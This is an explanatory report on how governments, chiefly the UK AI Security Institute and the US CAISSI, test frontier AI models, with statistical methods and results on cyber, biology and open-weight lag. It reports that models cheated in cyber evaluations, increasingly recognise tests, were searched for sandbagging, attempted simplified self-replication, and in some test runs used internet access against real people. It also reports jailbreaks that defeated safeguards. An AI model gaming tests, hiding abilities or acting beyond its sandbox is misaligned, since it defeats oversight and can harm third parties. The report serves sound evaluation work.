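# How governments assess AI capabilities and their readiness for governance

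## The bodies that assess AI and the questions they ask

In official assessments of artificial intelligence (AI), governments or bodies they have set up try to establish what AI systems can do, how those systems affect people and whether public institutions can cope with them. Most concern general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can perform a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do so, such as the large language models behind chatbots. In 2023 Britain assembled what it described as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. As of 2026, nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of public testing institutes, and a United Nations panel of 40 experts has issued its first report.

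Governments want this work largely because of a problem of timing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act before the evidence on a risk is firm may commit to measures that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public open to serious harm. The United Nations (2026) described much the same difficulty when it released its own panel's findings in July. Assessments can ease the dilemma a little, though not remove it, because a test that finds a dangerous ability before a model's release gives a government more time to respond.

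### Four questions

Testers have put most of their effort into finding out what a model can do. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, asks how much AI systems can help with cyberattacks and how well they can copy themselves. The answers describe what the model can do under test conditions, whether or not anyone ever uses it that way.

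A model's effect on people also depends on who uses it. Clear laboratory instructions may add nothing for a trained biologist and be useless to a novice without equipment. Researchers therefore measure uplift, which is how much better people perform a task with AI than with the resources they would otherwise use, such as an internet search. The US standards agency NIST, which houses the American testing centre, is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to such measurements. Surveys of workers, business statistics and incident reports also provide evidence of AI's effects outside the laboratory.

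Another kind of assessment examines rules and institutions for governance gaps, which are differences between what AI can do and what existing institutions can measure, supervise or remedy. In their review, Bengio and colleagues describe an emerging gap. Models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed before release. Even a carefully drafted law that makes release conditional on passing a test could therefore allow a dangerous model to be released. Bengio and colleagues also count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing frontier risks in 2025, but most such risk management remains voluntary.

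The last question is how prepared a given country is. Readiness here means a government's ability to understand, test and govern AI, not the maturity of the AI systems. It varies enormously between countries, as does the use of AI. Bengio and colleagues put adoption above half the population in some countries and probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. A minister can therefore learn little about their own country's regulators from a finding about global gaps.

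### The vocabulary of testing

A model is a trained program, such as one of those behind Claude, the assistant made by the American company Anthropic. Many developers keep a model's parameters, the numbers set during training, on their own servers and sell access to the model. Anyone can download, run and modify the parameters of an open-weight model, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, which the American centre evaluated in April 2026. The distinction matters to governments because a developer cannot recall copies that other people already hold.

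An AI agent is a system that plans multi-step tasks and carries them out with tools and little human supervision. A coding agent, for instance, reads a bug report, edits the files, runs the software and tries again if it fails. The model runs inside a scaffold, the software that manages its memory and tool calls. An agent's result depends on both, so the same model may do better or worse in another scaffold.

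A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare models. One common benchmark is GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. NIST used it with two others to demonstrate a statistical method on the results of 22 frontier models. Evaluation is a broader term for any structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, a team that spends a week trying to persuade a model to answer requests it has refused is evaluating it without a benchmark. Usage varies, however. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the testing institutes' International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" to mean a single set of tasks, and notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise.

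Elicitation is the effort testers make, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to bring out a model's full ability. For example, a tester might notice that a model misreads the answer format, rewrite the instructions and let it reason for longer. Without enough elicitation, the score understates what the model can do. If testers do too much on the same questions, however, the score begins to reflect the tuning. To avoid this, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends setting aside a few questions, perhaps two to five, for first exploration, then typically using 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the reported result. Testers should not look at the last group while they tune. The percentages are a rule of thumb, and the tuning share can be smaller when the set of questions is very large.

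An agent's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues reported that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. Newer models have gone well past that. The time horizon depends on the success rate chosen, so an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% may have a much shorter one at 80%.

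### Who assesses, and with what powers

Testing institutes run the models themselves. UK AISI tests models before and after release, and it gets access to unreleased models by collaborating with the companies that make them. It shares its findings with those companies, so that they can strengthen their safeguards, and with ministers and security agencies. Separate regulators, not the institute, decide how to respond to AI in their own fields, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on the institute's first two years of testing.

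The American counterpart has a more mixed job. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists its tasks: making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, and assessing both American and "adversary" systems. Unusually for a laboratory, CAISSI must also represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. It can draw on an interagency group on national security testing, which had participants from more than ten agencies as of May 2026, according to NIST. Its mandate does not allow it to forbid a release. However, it has a part in the administration's framework for testing frontier systems before deployment (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026), so its findings may carry more weight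 than its voluntary agreements suggest.

Other institutes in the network also publish on testing methods. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists recent examples from Singapore's institute on how to test a whole product and not only the model inside it, from Canada's on what testers should disclose, and from France's on what to test first when money and time are short. China is not a member of the network. The European Union, unlike the other members, can also enforce law. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research group's commentary on the expert review, gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the European Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI.

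International expert panels review existing research and do not test AI systems themselves. The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, synthesises research but makes no specific policy recommendations. In the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), member states asked the UN panel for one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and excluded military AI from its work. These panels can weigh conflicting studies and say how confident experts are, but they depend on what institutes, universities and companies choose to publish. Where nobody has run a test, they can only report that the evidence is missing.

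Statistical and economic organisations mostly study what happens in firms and labour markets, and rely on other people's tests for what models can do. A national statistics office can ask thousands of firms whether they use AI, as the US Census Bureau does, and in many countries it can require them to answer some of its surveys. Economists at bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) also estimate exposure, the share of a job's tasks that AI could perform or assist, which is not a forecast of job losses. The OECD has also produced scenarios for AI progress to 2030, which Bengio and colleagues drew on.

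The International Monetary Fund and the British consultancy Oxford Insights each publish a readiness index, which scores countries by combining indicators of their ability to use or govern AI. UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, reviews countries one at a time. None of the three tests AI models for these assessments, and none can compel a government to act. Their influence comes from publicity and from ministries that cite their own good rankings.

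Auditors and legislatures assess the state itself. The US Government Accountability Office and Britain's National Audit Office can examine whether public bodies know which AI systems they run and whether the spending achieved its purpose. Legislatures can question ministers, and only they can change the law, but their scrutiny sometimes comes after the decision. For example, the British technology secretary renamed the testing institute in February 2025 and explained the change to the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter ten days after announcing it (Kyle, 2025).

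### From Bletchley Park to CAISSI

Most of these arrangements go back to the AI Safety Summit that Britain held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. On the summit's closing day, 2 November, the government turned a four-month-old taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which it called the world's first. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said the institute would work on risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely, and announced partnerships with a new US AI Safety Institute and with Singapore. Governments at the summit also commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report*, whose first edition appeared in January 2025. In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network, which first met in San Francisco.

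Institutes then began to drop the word "safety". On 14 February 2025 the British institute became the AI Security Institute, with a new team on criminal misuse and a focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said that its work would not change. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which ruled out a focus on bias, one of the harms the institute had set out in 2023 to explore.

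The United States followed in June 2025, in sharper language. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and announced that the US institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The network also dropped "safety" from its title. In December 2025 the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced its present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain's new role as its coordinator.

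On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI through a resolution adopted without a vote. The panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution also established a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments hear the panel's report. The panel published a preliminary version of its report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

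On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order requiring federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). By 12 October, presumably as a result, CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The legal definition stayed the same (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026), so the new name implies no judgement about how capable the systems are. The centre's six tasks are also almost word for word those of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

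### Scores, harms and rankings

A test score is the share of a set of tasks that a model completed with particular prompts and tools. The main advantage of testing is that other testers can repeat the work, and can do so before the public has access to the model. It is harder to infer real-world ability from a score, so testers ask whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure (construct validity) and whether the result would hold outside the test (external validity). A multiple-choice chemistry exam may lack both as a measure of whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent. Scores also become less informative over time, because the questions may have appeared in the models' training data and because a benchmark no longer separates the best models once they all score near the top.

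Evidence of harm that has already happened doesn't require extrapolating from laboratory tests to the real world, but such harm is hard to count and to attribute to AI. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images is well documented, but that systematic data on how common or severe these harms are remain limited. A rise in reports may reflect more harm or more attention, and some of the frauds would have happened without AI. For the gravest risks, this evidence also comes too late to be useful, since a government that insisted on observed harm from AI-assisted biological weapons would have to wait for an attack. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

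A country ranking depends on what its compilers count and how much weight they give each item. In an invented example, one country scores 80 for digital infrastructure and 40 for regulation, and another scores 50 and 65. With equal weights, the first leads by 60 to 57.5. If the compilers count regulation twice, the second leads by 60 to about 53. Most indicators record conditions, such as a published strategy or a supply of graduates, that may or may not lead to competent supervision. Rank is also relative, so even the top country may lack the staff to test a frontier model.

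## How the UK AI Security Institute tests models and what it has found

UK AISI has published enough about its methods for readers to follow one evaluation from start to finish. One example is its cyber test of Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The institute's chemistry, biology and autonomy tests follow much the same stages with different tasks.

### From access to a score

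Testing begins when the developer gives the institute access to a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the first public summary of trends in its results, testers often cannot fine-tune the model, or train it further on examples they choose. They may therefore miss abilities that such training would bring out. Companies usually release frontier models with filters that block dangerous activity. Unlike ordinary customers, the institute can switch these filters off for a test, as AISI's *Incident Report* explains.

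Next the testers choose a risk, such as cyberattacks or biological misuse, and break it down into skills they can measure. For cyberattacks, the skills include finding a weakness in a program and exploiting it. Defenders need the same skills, so a model that scores high may also help them.

Many of the cyber tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a small target and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The institute sorts them into four levels by the experience a person would need, from no security experience to at least ten years. Each challenge tests particular skills in isolation. To test whether an agent can carry out a long sequence of actions, the institute uses simulated networks called cyber ranges. It tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network and that the institute estimates would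 take a person 20 hours. In chemistry and biology, the testers use two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, along with long-form tasks that ask for complete laboratory instructions.

Testers also give the model tools and a computing budget, set in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. On the range, the model works inside a simple scaffold with access to security software, and the scaffold condenses the record of an attempt when it grows too large (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). Mythos Preview had up to 50 million tokens per attempt at the harder challenges and 100 million at the range, and its results were still improving at that limit. In one experiment, two weeks of work on a leading model's scaffold, including its instructions and tools, raised its success rate on cyber tasks by nearly ten percentage points.

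Until the summer of 2026, the institute let agents in cyber tests use the open internet, because a human attacker would have it. In July, agents in 10 of 122 runs used this access to act against real people and organisations, though the institute found no resulting harm. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around 1 October, after tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and changing how it designs the tests (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

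A model may solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so testers repeat each task. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses ten attempts per task by default. Mythos Preview made an average of five attempts at each capture-the-flag challenge and ten at the range. Flags are easy to score because the model has either found the text or not. On the range, testers count completed steps, grouped into nine milestones, so an incomplete attempt can still earn credit. They also need to check how the model achieved its result, because the institute has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

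Open-ended answers in chemistry and biology are harder to mark, and the institute uses other AI models to grade them. These graders score laboratory instructions on a ten-point scale, where a score below five means an essential component is missing. The testers then had some of the instructions tried in a real laboratory to check the scores. Because graders can be unreliable, the institute has also published statistical models that estimate the grader's quality and the tested model's performance from the same data.

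The institute also compares models with human experts. On the science questions, people with PhDs or equivalent professional experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. For cyber tasks, the baseline is how long an expert takes. The institute timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. Other experts might have been faster or slower, and very few people have completed the longest tasks.

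The institute runs evaluations on Inspect, its own testing software, which it released as open source in April 2024. Inspect provides the functions that most evaluations share, such as writing and varying prompts, giving a model tools, holding a conversation over several turns and having another model grade the answers. Other laboratories can use it to run the same tests without writing their own software. In November 2024 the institute added a public collection of dozens of ready-made evaluations. Later additions include a toolkit for isolating agents from the computers around them and Inspect Scout, which helps testers search transcripts of agents' work. Another tool, optstop, saves money by stopping tasks once the estimate is precise and continuing those where the result is still uncertain.

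### How certain a success rate is

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at each of five tasks and succeeds 10, 9, 5, 1 and 0 times, which is 25 of 50 attempts, or 50%. A tester who counted every attempt as a separate piece of evidence would use the textbook formula for a proportion, √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50), and get a standard error of about 7 percentage points. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true value.

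This is too optimistic, because attempts at the same task share its difficulty and so are not independent. If a model has solved a task nine times in a row, the tenth result is fairly predictable and adds little information. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* therefore calculates a success rate for each task and treats each task as one observation. In the example, the rates are 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. Their standard deviation is about 0.45, and dividing it by √5 gives a standard error of about 20 percentage points.

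The 50 attempts are thus worth only about six independent ones. More repeats would hardly help. With 100 attempts at each task and the same success rates, the textbook formula would give about 2 points, but the figure based on tasks would still be 20. The testers would need more tasks. (They would not if they cared only about these five, since the uncertainty about the average on exactly these tasks is about 4 points. But nobody tests a model to find out about five puzzles.)

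Even the better formula is rough when there are few tasks, which is common in agent tests because each task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more general solution, a hierarchical Bayesian model. It is called hierarchical because the data are nested, with attempts grouped into tasks, tasks into subjects, and subjects into broader domains.

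Such a model would give each of the five tasks above its own unknown success probability, p, and treat the number of successes in ten attempts as following a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in ten tosses of a biased coin. It converts p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and treats the log-odds of all five tasks as draws from one bell curve, whose centre and width it estimates from the data. Each task's estimate therefore also depends on the results of the other tasks, which statisticians call partial pooling. A task with no successes in ten attempts gets an estimate slightly above zero, because the other tasks show that the AI system can do some work of this kind. The output is a credible interval, a range that contains the true value with, say, 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

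Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using data gathered with Inspect from 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The model's estimated success rate was 47% in coding (interval 44% to 49%) and 84% in reasoning (interval 83% to 85%). The ordinary standard errors were much narrower than these intervals. The method also changed the overall score. An average over all the questions is about 78%, because five in six of them concern reasoning, while the hierarchical estimate is midway between the scores for the two domains. The midpoint suits a claim about general ability, but the higher figure is more useful to someone who mostly asks reasoning questions.

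The method is more useful for testing agents. AISI's *HiBayES*, a plain-language companion to the paper, describes an agent benchmark on which models solved some tasks every time and others never, much as in the invented example. A later comparison of four statistical methods, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that methods that ignore the nesting give biased estimates and can produce differences between models that are not real. The hierarchical method was the most stable when data were scarce. Its main drawback is that analysts must state their assumptions in advance as prior distributions, which can influence the answer when there is very little data. However, other researchers can see these assumptions and dispute them.

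### The state of models in late 2025

The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests of more than 30 models. It covers models released up to October 2025 and does not name them or compare companies.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in 2025 | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apprentice-level cyber tasks | Under 9% (late 2023) | 50% | Suitable for someone early in a security career |
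| Software tasks of an hour or more | Under 5% (late 2023) | Over 40% | Time an expert would need |
| Open-ended biology questions | About 40% below experts (2022) | About 60% above experts | Experts scored 38% |
| Simplified self-replication tasks | Under 5% (early 2023) | Over 60% | None given |

In 2025, a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. By then, the length of cyber task that models could complete with a 50% success rate had grown from less than ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour, doubling roughly every eight months. Models still could not complete long attacks. In one cyber range with nine flags, they increasingly captured the easiest of the first three but seldom the other two.

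AISI reports chemistry and biology scores relative to those of experts with doctorates, so a result 60% above a baseline of 38% is a score of about 61%, not 98%, which is still a large lead. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% above the experts, who got 44%. In mid-2025, models also overtook experts on questions that included laboratory photographs. Models first wrote workable laboratory instructions in late 2024. They did less well when they had to complete a biological design task from beginning to end, for example by assembling DNA sequences in the correct order.

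These are mostly tests of what a model knows and can explain, so the institute also ran laboratory studies with novices.

The institute measured autonomy with software tasks and simplified versions of the steps a model would need to take to copy itself to other computers and keep running. Models did best at the early steps, such as obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install a copy and maintain access to it. The institute thought they were unlikely to succeed under real conditions. It also searched more than 2,700 transcripts for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none that reasoned openly about doing so, but the search could have missed a model that kept such plans out of its written reasoning.

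Results were most uneven for safeguards. Testers acting as attackers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request, for every system they tested, but the effort required varied widely. Getting around the protections against biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on one model and more than seven hours on another released six months later. This fortyfold increase is based on two models in the most heavily defended area. Basic attacks worked on other recent systems, and protections outside biology were often weaker.

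More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, differences in general capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The institute attributes most of the difference to how much work a company puts into its defences, which means companies can improve their safeguards without waiting for better models. Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone with a copy can easily remove the safeguards.

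The report's charts plot the best result so far, so their lines cannot fall even when a newer model does worse. They show how the frontier moved but are a poor guide to how a typical model performs. The institute also thinks it may have underestimated what models could do, because it did not always build a special scaffold or allow the largest computing budget.

### Faster progress in cyber tasks

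The cyber results soon became outdated. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the time horizon of frontier models on its cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The previous November, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. The revision raises the implied growth in a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

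The February estimate uses an 80% success rate and a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. Under those conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. The institute kept the budget low to compare models over time, but this means the estimate understates what they can do.

The trend rests on few models, but no single one accounts for it. When the analysts left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Other organisations get similar figures. Results on software tasks from METR, an American research non-profit, imply a doubling every 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm that tested ten security professionals, found a doubling time of 5.7 months for offensive cyber tasks since 2024 (The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*). The agreement is reassuring,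 but all three estimates use METR's method and would share any flaw in it.

Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived in the spring of 2026 and did much better than the trend implied. The institute had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and solved the sixth every time once the testers removed the token limit. Because the models hardly ever failed, the institute could not estimate the task length at which their success rate would drop to 80%. It could tell that both were far ahead of their predecessors, but not how far, or whether progress had permanently sped up.

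Time is also an imperfect measure of difficulty. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level challenges. This was rapid progress, since no model had completed any of them before April 2025. But the rate was well below the near-perfect results on the longest tasks, even though the model's budget for the challenges was twenty times as large. Some of the gap may be because the testers received a newer checkpoint in the meantime, and some is probably because models fail at certain things that human experts do quickly.

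### From simulated networks to real ones

Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish "Cooling Tower", the institute's other range at the time, which *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure does little to show whether it can attack industrial equipment.

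Within weeks the institute got better results from the newer checkpoint, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint was twice as good as the old one, because the standard 95% intervals overlap widely, running from about 11% to 60% for three successes and from about 31% to 83% for six. The first completion of Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of improvement, because no model had managed it before. Each test range is a single network, so even a hundred attempts would mainly measure performance on that network.

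The institute concluded from these successes that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it a way in. It drew no conclusion about well-defended ones. The Last Ones contained vulnerabilities that its designers had planted for an attacker to find. It had no security staff looking for intruders and little of the defensive software that companies use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

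The institute has since built a harder range, called Zero Energy, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber defence. The range has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a route for attackers. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved Zero Energy in every completed run (AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026)). An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The range therefore distinguishes the two newer models from the earlier one, but it cannot measure differences among models that solve it every time.

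This answers one of the main objections to the spring results, because a model that finds a route nobody planted cannot simply be discovering the solution its examiners had in mind. Luck is also a much less likely explanation when the model succeeds every time. But controls are only part of a defence. Real companies can also watch for suspicious activity, cut off an intruder and repair the weakness during the attack. To show that a model can beat a competent security team, testers would need to put such a team in the range and count how often the model reached its goal before the team stopped it.

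There is some evidence that the skills transfer to real systems. In July 2026 engineers at the AI Security Institute asked frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. For less than £150, one model found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's work and data by combining five separate steps. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The institute owned the system and could fix the problem, but the same ability would also be useful to an attacker.

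The Zero Energy results also apply to models whose cyber safeguards the institute had disabled. The public gets versions with safeguards in place, which a criminal would first have to defeat. Testers took between ten minutes and seven hours to defeat safeguards in biology, which suggests that this could be a minor obstacle or a serious one. The obstacle also may not last, because open-weight models have been reaching similar cyber abilities some months after closed ones.

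British officials have warned about AI's offensive cyber capability without waiting for a test against live defenders. In NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for all organisations. In September, however, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. Perhaps defenders had moved first, the strongest models were still out of most attackers' reach, or some attacks had gone unnoticed.

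## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail, according to US and UK tests

How soon attackers get strong cyber abilities depends partly on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In May 2026 the American centre, then called CAISI, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. In July UK AISI put recent open-weight models four to seven months behind. The two estimates cover different skills, so they conflict less than they seem to. CAISI also compared Chinese models with American ones, while UK AISI compared open models with closed ones, but for now both comparisons involve the same few models because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

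### How CAISI turned scores into months

CAISI tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five domains. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. In SWE-Bench Verified, a model must fix reported faults in real software, and in PortBench it must rewrite a program in another language. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
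|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | Three competition sets | 96–100% | 92–95% | 96–97% |
| All | Combined score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

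A plain average of the percentages would depend heavily on how many easy tests the suite happened to include. CAISI instead adapted item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the competence of students and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. Each AI model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

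A model whose ability (θ) equals a task's difficulty (δ) has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI chose the values of θ and δ that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, and gave each of the five domains equal weight.

The formula is easier to use with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out and only the difference in their abilities matters. On CAISI's scale, 400 points multiply the odds by ten, so

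ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which means its odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and about 61% of the time on one that V4 Pro solves 10% of the time.

To convert points to months, CAISI plots scores against release dates and fits a straight line to each country's frontier models, meaning those that beat every earlier model from that country. As an invented example, suppose the American line rises by 50 points a month and is at 1,200 when a Chinese model scores 800. The 400-point gap is then a lag of eight months. If the American line rose by 80 points a month, the same gap would be a lag of only five months. A lag can therefore shrink because the frontier is moving faster, even if the difference in ability stays the same.

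CAISI's lines were about eight months apart. V4 Pro also performed much like GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The 95% margin on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month at the invented rate, but it leaves out the effect of choosing other benchmarks, which can be much larger. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old.

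### The British estimate and the later models

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model to the closed model with the most similar results and counts the months between their release dates. It does not use a combined score. The testers gave each model five attempts at 70 short cyber tasks and ten runs at The Last Ones, the simulated attack on a company network.

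GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older. It got only as far on the range as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by five months on the short tasks, but it did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even at release. V4 Pro must therefore have trailed by more than seven months on long attacks, which is closer to CAISI's figure than the British headline figure is.

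UK AISI treats the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also could not tell whether the open models stalled because they lacked cyber skills or because they lost track of a long plan.

The same institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the gap had narrowed. The lag measures how long ago closed models passed the level that open models have now reached. Open models will not necessarily match Mythos Preview within seven months of its release, and UK AISI warns that its result does not predict whether they will repeat the latest jumps.

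CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber, as UK AISI had. Across all domains, it found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, which implies a lag of six months. This is not strictly comparable with the eight months for V4 Pro, because CAISI changed its tests between the two reports. It dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

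In the assessment's safeguard tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused during ten exploit-building tasks with no stated malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, but none of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it when it worked as an agent.

The two governments then jointly tested Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released on 16 July 2026. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. The assessment gives no lag in months, and its combined cyber score for Kimi K3 has a wide margin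 of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the controls (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). The company built GLM-5.3 on the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, so the improvement in two months came from further training, not a larger model (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). In its assessment of 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

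Fasano and colleagues go further in an analysis published through Anthropic, writing that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived", five months after its announcement. They also report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic sells a competing model, so it has an interest in this comparison. Two outside groups are more cautious. The research group Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on its cyber index, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm has recorded for an open model (AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026)).

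### Why the estimates differ

| Model | Tester | What the test covered | Closest match | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Benchmarks it selected | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Cyber range | Below Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
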